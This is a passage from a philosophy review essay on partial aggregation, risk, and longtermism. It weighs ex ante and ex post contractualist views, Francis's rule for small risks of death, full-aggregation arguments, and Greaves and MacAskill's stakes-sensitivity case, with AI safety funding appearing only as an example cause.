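Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that partial aggregationists could avoid the conclusion by deciding which claims are relevant before discounting them, instead of afterwards. Without the discount, each inhabitant has a claim against death, just as each patient does. All hundred million claims are therefore relevant, and the discount applies only after they have been counted.

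| Order | Inhabitant's claim when judged for relevance | Total for the research | Total for the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount first | 0.0000005 of a life, not relevant | 0 | about 10 |
| Judge relevance first | a whole life, relevant | 50 | about 10 |

Curran replies with the flight path example. If we judge relevance before discounting, we compare the passengers' convenience with the islander's death. Convenience is not relevant to death, so we disregard the passengers' claims. Even after we discount the islander's claim, there is nothing to weigh against it, so the route is forbidden no matter how safe the planes are. Curran considers a theory unworkably risk averse if it never lets people impose a tiny risk of death for the sake of smaller benefits.

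This is a good reply to anyone who always judges relevance before discounting. But a partial aggregationist could count a claim if it is strong enough either before or after discounting. The passengers' claims would count after discounting, because a saved hour is comparable to a tiny chance of death. The inhabitants' claims would count before discounting, because one death is comparable to another. On this view, the airline could open its route and Arthur could fund the research.

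Steuwer considers a similar proposal, on which even a small risk of death remains relevant to serious harms because death is so serious, and finds several problems with it. An ex ante theorist could adopt the same proposal and add up everyone's small risks under the roulette wheel, which would leave less reason to take the ex post view. This may be a problem for ex post theorists, but it would help anyone who thinks Arthur should fund the research.

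Steuwer next raises a more awkward problem, in which a rescuer can save only one of two people from death, and saving one of them requires an ambulance that will expose somebody to a trivial risk of a fatal accident. If such risks always count, the rescuer must save the person who doesn't need the ambulance. Frances Kamm holds that a rescuer should not choose one person over another because saving that person would also cure a bystander's sore throat, and Steuwer thinks the risk from the ambulance is no better a reason.

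The proposal also gives unidentified victims less protection than identified ones. Steuwer supposes that missing fifteen minutes of a World Cup match is as bad for someone as a one-in-forty-million risk of death. We should surely let a million people watch the match rather than spare one person this risk, so the viewers' claims can add up against small risks of death. The claims of enough viewers could then outweigh forty million of these risks, which amount to one expected death. Yet no number of viewers could outweigh the suffering of Jones, an identified victim.

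These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that discounting first is correct. Someone might think it worse to disregard fifty expected deaths than to let the risk from an ambulance break a tie. Francis has also proposed a rule that lets small risks of serious harm add up.

### Claims from the far future

Arthur's choice concerns people who will be alive within the next few decades, whereas longtermists are often more interested in people who won't be born for thousands of years. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno 2022) finds that non-aggregation doesn't immediately settle the dispute over longtermism, though an opponent might expect it to because there are so many of these future people.

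Moreno starts from a strict view inspired by John Taurek, who denied that it is better to save five people than one. On a version defended by Weyma Lübbe, a rescuer who can save either five people or one should toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. When people have different amounts at stake, Moreno's non-aggregationist favours those with the strongest individual claims, who are the people who would benefit most from help or who are worst off. If most people who will ever live are yet to be born, the person with the strongest claim is probably one of them. Strict non-aggregation therefore seems at first to favour the far future, even though it gives no weight to numbers as such.

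The conclusion changes when Moreno takes account of how likely we are to succeed in helping. In one case, a thousand people are on a ship, and a rescuer can lower the chance that it sinks by 0.001. In another, a thousand people have a disease, and a medicine would lower each one's chance of dying by 0.001. Each intervention saves one person in expectation. The chance of saving anybody at all is:

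- on the ship, 0.001, because the passengers all live or die together
- with the disease, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, because each patient's fate is separate

Moreno thinks a non-aggregationist has reason to prefer the second intervention because it will probably satisfy at least one strong claim. Preventing extinction and making AI safe are more like saving the ship, since they affect all future generations at once. Moreno therefore tentatively recommends focusing on the near to medium term. More people will probably live in the next few centuries than are alive today, some of them will have very strong claims, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping them.

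By this measure, it makes no difference whether the ship carries a thousand people or a billion. A strict non-aggregationist has to accept that, but most people will not. Moreno's conclusion is also about when the people we help will live, and does not rule out work to prevent extinction. A dangerous AI system could kill people who are alive now, and Moreno accepts that non-aggregationists can support efforts to reduce extinction risks if those efforts are likely enough to succeed.

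In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) finds two kinds of conflict between longtermism and limits on aggregation.

In the first kind of case, the long-term benefits are reliable but small for each person. Lisa must spend a million dollars from a will on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Longtermists who add up all benefits should prefer the foundation, but anyone who limits aggregation will save the life.

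In the second kind, the benefits are large but unlikely. Sarah can give a million dollars to GiveDirectly, which would give cash to about a thousand very poor households. Or she can give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research organisation, for a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen follows Frick in measuring claims ex ante and concludes that Sarah should help the poor households.

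According to Heikkinen, work against extinction has both features. Its chance of success is tiny, and even if it succeeds, a future person plausibly benefits less from being brought into existence than a living person does from escaping extreme poverty. Heikkinen therefore advises longtermists to argue against limits on aggregation instead of trying to accommodate them.

Greaves and MacAskill have replied that moral constraints give way when the stakes are high enough. Lying is usually wrong, for instance, but we should lie to a murderer if ten people will otherwise die. Heikkinen points out that each of those ten people has a much stronger claim than the murderer. It doesn't follow that we should let one person die to prevent broken nails for everyone in the history of the universe, although the total stakes could be just as high.

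Heikkinen's verdict about Sarah assumes that the AI research is better in expectation than the cash transfers, but not overwhelmingly so. Heikkinen stipulates this in a footnote because, like Frick, Heikkinen accepts that the strongest individual claim is only one of the things that make an act right. Longtermists believe that the research is overwhelmingly better. If they are right, Heikkinen's argument doesn't establish what Sarah should do.

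### Does it matter whether people die together?

Arthur would save fifty lives in expectation whether the risks are independent or dependent, yet Curran's ex post theorist funds the research in one case and must not fund it in the other. Curran doesn't find this strange, because on this account "mathematical expectations are not normatively significant in and of themselves". They matter when we can use them to judge what is likely to happen, and so what we can say to the people we fail to help.

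Steuwer shows that if ex post theorists accept this, they can no longer treat two cases alike whenever the expected number of deaths is the same. They usually want to do so, because someone's death is no less bad for that person when other people die too. But if they discount claims, they have to allow the release of the Californian gas to save one man's leg, even though they would not spin the roulette wheel for the same purpose and one person dies in expectation either way. They also lose much of their case against the ex ante view, which they accuse of neglecting people whose identities we don't know, because they neglect such people themselves in cases like the gas.

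Victor Tadros gives one reason to accept unequal treatment. Suppose we can either let exactly one person die or take a gamble with a 25 percent chance that nobody dies, a 50 percent chance that one person dies and a 25 percent chance that two do. Tadros would take the gamble because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid harm that is certain to occur. Steuwer replies that this view makes a second death count for less than the first, and he sees no reason why the separateness of persons should support that.

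Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, offers a different reason. In one example, someone must either fire a revolver at a person, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the person facing the revolver certainly exists, and the box may be empty. Contractualists want to justify their acts to actual people, so Zameska says they should destroy the box, because firing the revolver would endanger an actual person when there may be nobody in the box to protect.

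Even if Zameska is right about the box, the argument doesn't help Curran much. The inhabitants of Arthur's country all exist, whether their risks are independent or shared, so they are in the position of the person facing the revolver. The argument applies more naturally to future people, who may never exist. Zameska also acknowledges that the argument seems to favour destroying the box even if there is a one-in-six chance that it contains a hundred people, and that some readers may take this as an objection to contractualism itself.

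Many cases fall between complete independence and complete dependence. Suppose that the inhabitants live in a million villages of a hundred people each, and that a disaster would kill everyone in one village but leave the others untouched. Each village has a one-in-a-million risk, which the research would halve. The chance that at least one village will be destroyed is about 63 percent without the research and about 39 percent with it. If the inhabitants instead lived in a hundred provinces of a million people each, and each province faced the same risk as each village did, the chance that at least one province would be destroyed would be about 0.01 percent without the research and 0.005 percent with it.

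Each person's risk is the same in both arrangements, and the research still saves fifty people in expectation. But as the communities grow, the discounted claims become weaker, and at some point a partial aggregationist who follows Curran will stop counting them. Only the number of neighbours who would die alongside each victim has changed. It is hard to see why an inhabitant should accept that this weakens their claim to protection.

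Curran is right that Arthur would have more explaining to do if he knew that fifty people were going to die. That is a reason to give independent risks their full weight, but a much weaker reason to disregard shared risks, because if the catastrophe happens, Arthur will owe a hundred million people an explanation. He could tell them that the catastrophe was very unlikely, but he could also have told any one of the fifty that their death was very unlikely.

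Curran has doubts about the conclusion too, partly because the same reasoning would condemn much of what we do to prepare for natural disasters. Curran thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, and also forbid us from letting the man on the railway track die so that the passengers can be on time. There may be no consistent theory that does both.

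## Why some views that limit aggregation still favour reducing catastrophic risk

Francis tries to construct a theory on which no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but enough small risks of death can. Such a theory would imply that a donor should sometimes make a catastrophe slightly less likely instead of saving a few people's lives.

Suppose we can either save the hundred Texans, who will otherwise die, or protect the eight million New Yorkers, who each face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death from a single event. Ex ante theorists and most ex post theorists would save the Texans, for the same reasons they would treat Arthur's patients. Francis thinks they are all mistaken, and begins the argument with a case in which people are certain to die.

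### One named man against eight hundred

Suppose a lottery will pick eight hundred of the eight million New Yorkers at random and kill them. A rescuer can save either these eight hundred people or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker faces a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, so on the ex ante view the rescuer should save Ted. Critics call this the problem of statistical lives.

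In a more extreme version, a lottery will kill one trillion of Andromeda's quintillion people, so each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, while Ted stands to lose only his left hand. If a risk that small is not relevant to the loss of a hand, an ex ante theorist has to save Ted's hand and let a trillion people die. Francis regards this as a reductio of the view.

Steuwer accepts verdicts of this kind, at least when the numbers are smaller. He would spin the roulette wheel over California to save Bob's leg even if it would kill ten people, because each of the forty million inhabitants would have only a one-in-four-million chance of dying. He argues that anyone who disagrees will have circular preferences. We would give all Californians a vaccine that spares them a two-month limp, even if it will kill about ten of them, so we care more about preventing the limps than about preventing ten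 statistical deaths. If we also care more about preventing those deaths than about saving Bob's leg, we should presumably prevent the limps rather than save the leg. But people who limit aggregation will save the leg, because a temporary limp is so much less bad than losing a leg.

Steuwer also objects to describing the choice as one between ten deaths and a leg, since this already assumes that outcomes are what matter. He would describe it as a choice between saving Bob's leg and very slightly reducing the risk to each of millions of people. It would be wrong for any of them to let Bob lose his leg to avoid such a small risk. They would have to call an ambulance for him, for example, even if there were a one-in-four-million chance that it would skid and kill them.

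Francis replies that partial aggregation leads to circular preferences even when nobody faces any risk. Someone may think that enough lost legs can outweigh a death, and that enough broken fingers can outweigh those lost legs, but deny that any number of broken fingers can outweigh the death. Both descriptions of the choice are accurate. If the rescuer saves Ted, eight million people face a small risk, and eight hundred of them will die.

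Steuwer's point about the ambulance has the same weakness as Curran's sacrifice test, because how much risk one New Yorker must accept alone to save Ted doesn't determine how much eight million must accept together.

Steuwer also allows exceptions to the ex ante verdict. Most people who believe in rights think we may violate them to avert a moral catastrophe, and he thinks we may likewise depart from contractualism when there are enough statistical victims. A trillion deaths would surely be enough. But he doesn't say whether eight hundred would be, and an ex ante theorist can't settle this by comparing people's prospects, because each person's prospects are the same however many people are in the lottery.

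Frick also concedes that the number of people affected can override the ex ante verdict, and explains this by distinguishing two kinds of moral reason. Reasons of equity come from individuals' complaints and usually favour whoever has the most at stake. Reasons of well-being come from how much better or worse off our actions make people, and they can decide the case in favour of the eight hundred New Yorkers.

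We can't simply add up the reasons of well-being, though. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out that we would then sometimes have to prevent headaches rather than deaths. Frick agrees that a pluralist needs an account on which eight hundred deaths can outweigh one death but headaches can't. Francis argues that such an account would already tell us how to limit aggregation under risk, so we would no longer need reasons of equity.

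That conclusion may be premature, because reasons of equity could still explain why the rescuer should save Ted if the lottery would kill only two people. But pluralism doesn't help Arthur much, since he still has to work out whether forty extra expected lives outweigh his reasons to help his patients.

### Do ex post views respect separate persons?

Ex post theorists can easily explain why the rescuer should not save Ted, since they know that eight hundred people will die if the rescuer does. Francis objects that their reasoning violates the separateness of persons, which is the usual reason for limiting aggregation.

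The objection relies on two principles. One is that only individuals have claims. The other, which Francis calls the Individualist Restriction on Claims, is that the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many other people have claims like it. This restriction is weaker than Scanlon's original ban on combining people's objections, because it allows us to add claims together once we have judged each one separately.

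To show the conflict, Francis describes several lotteries with a hundred million tickets, in which whoever holds the losing ticket dies. Stopping any of these lotteries will cause ninety-nine million other people to break a finger. In the crowd's lottery, ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each. In Ted's lottery, he holds ninety-nine million tickets himself. In Bill's lottery, he is the only person to enter and has a single ticket. The argument runs as follows:

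1. Ted has a 99 percent chance of dying. Broken fingers are not relevant to this, so we must stop his lottery.
2. The crowd's lottery also has a 99 percent chance of killing someone. Ex post theorists treat it like Ted's, so they must hold that broken fingers are not relevant there either.
3. Bill has only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of dying. We may let his lottery go ahead to prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital although this slightly endangers pedestrians. The broken fingers are therefore relevant to Bill's claim.
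4. Everyone in the crowd faces exactly the same risk as Bill. If broken fingers are relevant to his claim, they must be relevant to each of theirs.

So an ex post theorist has to say either that Bill's claim gets stronger when other people enter the lottery, or that there is a further claim that nobody in the crowd holds.

Otsuka would reply that a real person will die, and that this person has the strong claim. Suppose it will be Bill. Francis asks whether Bill also has a strong claim when he enters alone with the same losing ticket. If he does, we should stop his lottery only when his ticket is going to lose, which we can't know in advance. If he doesn't, the strength of his claim depends on whether other people are present. We could repeat this reasoning for everyone else in the crowd. For the same reason, Francis thinks it doesn't help to say that someone has a strong claim but there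 is no fact yet about who.

Steuwer gives an example in which the ex post verdict depends on who makes the decision. Every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless the authorities put a chemical in the water. The chemical gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. Across the state, there is about a 63 percent chance that somebody will die, so an ex post theorist may have to forbid the chemical. Santa Barbara County has only about 450,000 residents, and the chance of a death there is slightly over 1 percent, which may be low enough to permit it. If the other counties are small enough too, each county may add the chemical even though the state may not, and every resident faces the same risk either way.

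These are serious problems, but ex post theorists can avoid contradiction by giving up the Individualist Restriction. Francis accepts this, but challenges them to explain what would then be wrong with adding up headaches. They could answer with Rüger's point about the mine, that one person will suffer the whole loss, whereas nobody suffers all the headaches. This seems a good answer when somebody is almost certain to die, but it is less useful for a catastrophe that will probably never kill anyone. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that considers both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under.

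### How small risks can add up

Francis uses the Individualist Restriction together with the judgment about Ted to reach a conclusion about shared risks:

1. The rescuer should save the eight hundred New Yorkers rather than Ted, and should do so because of the New Yorkers' claims. Each New Yorker must therefore have a claim that is relevant to Ted's.
2. The relevance of a claim can't depend on other people's presence, so a single New Yorker with a one-in-ten-thousand risk would also have a relevant claim.
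3. Nor can it depend on whether the New Yorkers would die separately or together, so their claims are still relevant when one event threatens all eight million.
4. A small risk of a harm is therefore always relevant to the certainty of the same harm.

If so, the rescuer should protect the eight million New Yorkers rather than the hundred Texans.

Even if one person's tiny risk is relevant to someone else's certain death, a rescuer who can help only Ted or one New Yorker will still help Ted, whose claim is ten thousand times as strong. Counting the tiny risk as relevant is therefore less odd than it may seem. The third step is more controversial, and Curran has to reject it to count independent risks but disregard shared ones.

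Francis also appeals to respect. It would insult the dying Texans to tell them we preferred to prevent headaches, but Francis doesn't think it would insult them to say we were protecting millions of people from a small chance of death. Curran has the opposite reaction to the case of Arthur's patients, so the appeal to respect is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

The conclusion might seem to prove too much. If a tiny risk of death is strong enough to count against certain death, we might expect it to exclude trivial harms, so that we could never drive anyone to hospital with a broken finger. To avoid this, Francis distinguishes three things that philosophers may mean by the strength of a claim:

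- its aggregative strength, which is how much it adds to the total if it is relevant
- its irrelevance-making strength, which is its power to exclude weaker claims
- its relevance-retaining strength, which is its power to remain relevant next to stronger claims

Under the rule that Francis calls "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance", a claim can be weak but still relevant, although philosophers have usually assumed that strength and relevance go together. The amount of well-being a person can expect to lose determines how much their claim adds to the total and which other claims it excludes. The worst harm they might suffer, however unlikely, determines whether their claim remains relevant. We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, as on Voorhoeve's rule.

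| Claim in Arthur's case | Aggregative strength | Irrelevance-making strength | Relevance-retaining strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's | nearly 1 life | nearly 1 life | 1 life |
| One inhabitant's | 0.0000005 of a life | 0.0000005 of a life | 1 life |

The worst that can happen to an inhabitant is death, so the inhabitants' claims are relevant to the patients' claims. Arthur should fund the research because it would save fifty lives in expectation, compared with about ten among the patients. If it lowered each person's risk by the same amount in a smaller country, he should still fund it as long as the country had more than about twenty million inhabitants.

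This rule can accommodate Curran's example of the flight path. The islander's tiny risk of death has almost no power to exclude other claims, so the airline may consider its passengers' convenience and open the route. But the man on the railway track is almost certain to die if the train doesn't stop. His claim excludes the passengers' claims not to be late, so the bystander must save him.

However, judging relevance by the worst harm someone might suffer is a problem, since almost anything might lead to death. A few of the football fans in Scanlon's Transmitter Room might be so upset by the interruption that they have a heart attack. If every viewer has even a one-in-a-billion chance of this, every viewer has a claim that is relevant to Jones's. Under the rule, we then add up everything the viewers can expect to lose, including their annoyance, and with a large enough audience Jones must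 wait until the match is over. Francis could prevent this by amending the rule to divide each viewer's claim in two and count only the risk of a heart attack.

### Random victims and uncertain identities

Francis considers two objections that also apply to the standard ex ante view. In the first, a randomly chosen Californian will die unless we intervene, but we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. Each Californian has only a tiny chance of being the victim, so nobody's claim is strong enough to exclude the Texans' claims. If there are enough Texans, the rule favours preventing the migraines. Joe Horton thinks this disqualifies any theory of partial aggregation. He argues that it would be bizarre to put a named person's life before any number of migraines but not do the same for a person chosen at random.

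Francis replies that a person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint if we fail to help, but that nobody does when the victim could be anyone. We also accept some random deaths for trivial benefits. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015 on one estimate, and in-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 percent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Few of us think it obvious that manufacturers must stop. We would be more inclined to think so if production released a chemical sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

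This does suggest that we treat the two kinds of death differently, but knowing the victims' names may not be the only reason. Another may be that nobody can trace a particular death to a particular screen, because pollution from the factories mixes with pollution from everywhere else. If the manufacturers instead spun a roulette wheel that killed a hundred people a year, many of us would want them to stop, even though the victims were chosen at random.

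The second objection is that people's risks depend on how we identify them. Suppose a virus will kill Superman unless we cure him, and will harm everyone else in the city, though not quite badly enough for their claims to count against a claim to be saved from certain death. We can cure either Superman or everyone else. We know that he is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, and each seems equally likely. If we assign claims by legal name, two people each have a 50 percent risk of death, so the other inhabitants' claims count and we should cure them. If we assign a claim to Superman, he is certain to die and we must save him. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a related difficulty, arguing that the principle of choosing what is in everyone's expected interest is not completely defined.

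Francis's solution is that, when everyone has the same information, the claim we assign to each person must match that person's own assessment of the risk. Everyone in the crowd's lottery would say that they had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of dying, so their claims should reflect that chance. Superman knows who he is, so the solution doesn't cover his case, which Francis leaves open.

### When the victim becomes known

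Once we learn which Californian will die, the rule requires us to save that person rather than prevent the Texans' migraines, even though only our knowledge has changed. The same happens with Rüger's hostages, where the rule agrees with Frick's view that the bystander must spare the person in the weak box only if everyone can see who it is.

Frick deals with part of this problem through a "Decomposition Test", which divides a policy into separate actions and requires each action to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. For example, everybody's prospects might improve if researchers chose a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments. But this policy fails the test because the researchers would then have to impose severe hardship on particular people, and they couldn't justify this to those people.

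Steuwer applies the test to a possibly untrue story about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Pilots there had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have raised this to one in two by drawing lots and sending half the pilots out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return. They rejected the plan, even though it would have improved every pilot's chances before the draw. After the draw, they would have had to order particular men to fly to certain death.

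The test also gives Arthur a reason to treat his patients, even if a policy of funding the research would have improved everyone's prospects before anyone fell ill. To carry out this policy, he would have to withhold treatment from ten people who were already dying, and he couldn't justify that to them on the ex ante view.

The Decomposition Test doesn't help when a single action decides everything. If the bystander lets the villain fire at an opaque box, no further action against a known person follows. The test also seems to allow the medical experiments if a machine selects the subjects and operates on them without anyone learning who they are. Steuwer thinks it is objectionable to doom somebody even if we don't know who it is, because that person never had a chance of escaping, unlike someone who is merely unlucky. He therefore measures claims by objective risk.

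Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against relying on people's prospects when we can already tell what we would do if we knew more. In their example, two ten-year-old boys named Adam and Bill will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. On a scale where perfect sight is worth 1, one medicine will leave both boys with impaired vision worth 0.8. The other will preserve one boy's sight completely and leave the other boy with a severe impairment worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the lucky one. The second medicine gives each boy better prospects:

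0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which boy would do worse under the riskier medicine, she would choose the equal one, because she rightly cares enough about whoever is worse off. She would make this choice whether that boy was Adam or Bill, so she should make it without knowing which. The fact that a guardian for each boy would have agreed to the riskier medicine doesn't justify it, because the loser's guardian would have refused if he had known the outcome. If it matters in itself that both boys had a fair chance, Teresa can count this when she compares the outcomes, and she may then prefer the riskier medicine.

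This argument supports Francis's judgment about Ted. A rescuer who knew which New Yorkers were going to die would save eight hundred people rather than one, whoever they were, and so should do the same without knowing. But the argument counts against Francis's rule in the migraine case, because we would save the Californian whoever that turned out to be. For the same reason, the bystander should spare whoever is in the weak box.

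The argument can't settle the choice between the Texans and the New Yorkers. We would save the New Yorkers if we knew that the disaster was going to happen, and the Texans if we knew that it wasn't. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve recognise that their argument doesn't apply when everyone fares well or badly together. Francis therefore has to rely on the Individualist Restriction to get from the lottery to a shared catastrophe. Arthur can't work out what he would do with full information either. There is a one-in-two-million chance that he would fund the research and save a hundred million people, and otherwise he would treat his patients.

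## Full aggregation and how effective altruists received the objection

Francis thinks that small risks of death should add up but headaches should not, while full aggregationists think that both should. On their view, Arthur should fund the research simply because fifty expected lives are more than ten, and a rescuer should let one person die if that is the only way to prevent enough headaches.

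Hardly anyone likes the second verdict, but its defenders think we already act on it. The utilitarian philosopher Alastair Norcross points out that lower speed limits would save lives, yet most of us don't think governments must impose them if they would add a few minutes to each driver's day. An ex ante theorist can reply that faster roads are in each driver's interest. That reply is less convincing when applied to people who live beside the road and rarely travel on it.

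Full aggregationists also distrust our intuitions about very large numbers. Nobody can picture a billion headaches, and we probably feel much the same about a billion as about a million.

### Caring about each person separately

Critics of aggregation say that adding up claims ignores the separateness of persons. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, replies that the critics are the ones who ignore it. Someone who just wants something sweet may be equally happy with fudge or chocolate, and will lose interest in one after eating the other. But someone who wants two things independently would rather have both. Similarly, if we care about people independently, we will want each of them to be saved whatever happens to the others, so five deaths will frustrate five of our desires rather than one.

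Chappell contrasts two imaginary people. "Aggregating Amy" has a separate desire for each person to flourish. "Generic Jim" wants only that whoever is worst off should be less badly off, so he stops caring about someone's suffering as soon as he finds a person who suffers more. Chappell can't see how anyone could think Jim the better person. Amy also doesn't treat people as interchangeable. If she can save only one of two people, she will regret the loss of the other, and she would have regretted a different loss had she chosen differently.

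According to Chappell, philosophers use "the separateness of persons" for three different ideas:

- that no number of small harms can outweigh a large one
- that trade-offs between people are harder to justify than trade-offs within one life
- that each person matters independently of everyone else

Chappell thinks that only the third is a truism, and that the first is false.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that a second death adds nothing to the first. But few of the philosophers in this dispute resemble Jim. Partial aggregationists add up deaths, and Scanlon now allows several people's reasons to count together. Someone could also care independently about every headache and every life, but care so much more about lives that no number of headaches would outweigh a single life, and still prefer fewer headaches whenever no life was at stake.

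The argument is more troubling for those who ignore weak claims when somebody's life is at stake. Frances Kamm would not let a sore throat break a tie between two people who are about to die. The person with the sore throat matters no less when lives are at stake, so Kamm has to explain why their discomfort then gives the rescuer no reason to help them. Curran has to explain the same thing about the hundred million people in Arthur's country.

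### A chain of small steps

Norcross's main argument against partial aggregation begins with a death and replaces it, one step at a time, with milder harms to more people:

1. One death is less bad than some larger number of people losing both legs.
2. Those injuries are less bad than some still larger number of people losing one leg.
3. Further steps lead through broken bones and migraines to mild headaches. At each step the harm is only a little milder and many more people suffer it.
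4. If one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
5. Therefore some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

If the number of people grows tenfold at each of twenty steps, the last group contains 100 quintillion people. We were not thinking about groups that large when we formed the intuition that headaches could never outweigh a death.

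One way to resist this argument is to reject one of the small steps and hold that, at some point, the milder harm stops counting against the more serious one. It is hard to place that point without seeming arbitrary. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, suggested that it may depend on events in people's lives. For instance, losing a second of life is trivial, but losing enough years may prevent someone from ever marrying, and a marriage either happens or doesn't.

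Partial aggregationists who follow a rule like Voorhoeve's usually reject the fourth step instead. Under such a rule, a claim's relevance depends on what it competes with, so they can accept every comparison between neighbouring harms. Their preferences are then circular, as Francis acknowledges. If a rescuer could change plans repeatedly, each change might be an improvement under this rule, yet the rescuer would end up curing headaches while someone died.

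Curran can accept the whole chain. It concerns which outcome is worse, and Curran's claim is about what we ought to do.

Joe Horton has a version that uses risk and is explicitly about what we ought to do. With illustrative numbers, it goes like this:

1. We should spare one person a migraine rather than spare someone else a one-in-a-million chance of death.
2. If we face a million such choices, involving different people each time, we should choose the same way in all of them. Suppose that exactly one of the million people at risk will die if we do. Together, our choices prevent a million migraines and cause us to let one person die.
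3. It makes no difference whether we know who that person is.
4. Therefore we should sometimes prevent migraines rather than save a known person's life.

The first step is hard to deny, since we slightly endanger pedestrians when we drive to the pharmacy for a friend's migraine tablets. Ex post theorists reject the second step. They can approve of each choice separately but not of all of them together, because then they know somebody will die. Ex ante theorists and Francis reject the third step, because a known victim has a much stronger claim than any of the million people had beforehand. Horton thinks both replies are too implausible to save partial aggregation.

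The replies are no stranger than letting someone die to prevent migraines, but critics of aggregation can no longer say that only their opponents must accept an unbelievable verdict.

### From "best" to "ought"

Even if adding up tells us which outcome is best, we may not be obliged to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, try to close this gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

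1. When the stakes are very high, there are no serious moral constraints and the cost to ourselves is comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions we face today are like this.
3. In those decisions, therefore, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

The first premise allows for absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, and doesn't require people to give up everything they care about. It is meant to apply to someone who has already decided to give money away and is choosing where to send it.

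The stakes are high because Greaves and MacAskill count future people. They suggest that $1 billion spent carefully on AI safety would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. Even on the lowest of their three estimates of the future population, 100 trillion, a gift of $100 would then be worth:

($100 / $1,000,000,000) × (1/100,000) × 100,000,000,000,000 = 100 lives

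A gift of $10,000 would be worth ten thousand lives, although it would reduce the risk by only one in ten billion.

Curran's driverless train is a counterexample to the first premise. If there are enough passengers, their delays add up to very high stakes. The bystander would not violate anyone's rights by letting them arrive on time, and can pull the lever without personal sacrifice. So if letting the man die is the best option, the premise implies that the bystander ought to let him die. Full aggregationists can accept this, but Greaves and MacAskill intended the premise to appeal to people who aren't consequentialists.

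Andreas Mogensen also rejects the principle. His explanation is that adding up may be the right way to rank outcomes but the wrong way to measure our reasons for bringing them about. An action could then have excellent consequences even though we have little reason to perform it. Curran goes further and argues that doubts about aggregation undermine even the claim that many long-term projects are permissible.

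In an early draft, Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the intuition behind anti-aggregative views with a choice between saving a life and giving lollipops to any number of people. In the later version, they reply that rejecting aggregation may prove too much. Their examples are a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, and people deciding whether to vote, join an important protest or reduce their carbon footprint. In each case, one person's action brings only a tiny expected benefit to anyone else. Yet in at least some of these cases the person is clearly obliged to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the high stakes are the most natural explanation.

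Contractualists explain the wartime example differently. They assess principles, and a principle that let everyone stay at home in wartime would leave each of their neighbours with a good deal to lose. It would also be unfair to leave the fighting to others. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that this difference, which Arthur sees as the one in dispute, may be relevant.

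Charlotte Unruh argues that we have a duty to help others often enough but no general duty to do the most good. Chappell disagrees and defends stakes-sensitivity, the view that the more is at stake, the less freedom we have to pursue our favourite causes. In Chappell's example, someone's finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's own cause is music. If a second button would support the arts, and only one of the two can work, some people may think either choice is permissible. But they will agree that one must press the first button if it would prevent a genocide.

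Chappell adds that good people want to know more than the minimum morality requires of them. Even if nobody has a duty to choose the best option, someone deciding where to give has good reason to look for it.

Both points are persuasive against Unruh, but they don't answer Curran. The victims of a genocide have the strongest possible claims, so someone who refuses to add up small claims will press the same button as Chappell. And Arthur is already looking for more than the minimum when he asks where his money should go, to which Curran answers that he should treat the patients.

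### What critics of longtermism would have to give up

Several critics have claimed that longtermism is obviously false, and would be false even if we had good ways to help huge numbers of future people. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) works out what this claim would commit them to, considering only which outcomes and gambles are better, not what anyone ought to do.

Wilkinson assumes, in the critics' favour, that we can always improve the lives of everyone alive today with certainty, that any attempt to improve the distant future has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, and that a successful attempt would change which people are born. Critics who reject longtermism whatever the facts must say that trying to improve the distant future is never better than the certain benefit, however large the future population and however much better its members' lives would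 be.

Wilkinson first considers a choice without risk. Suppose there is one present person and there will be two future people, and that 1 stands for a great life and 0 for one that is merely okay:

| Outcome | Present person | Future people A and B | Future people C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 and 0 | never exist |
| Great future | 0 | never exist | 1 and 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 and 0 | never exist |

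The second and third outcomes each contain two great lives and one okay life, so these outcomes are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. The third is better than the first because it contains the same people and is better for A and worse for nobody. The great future is therefore better than the great present.

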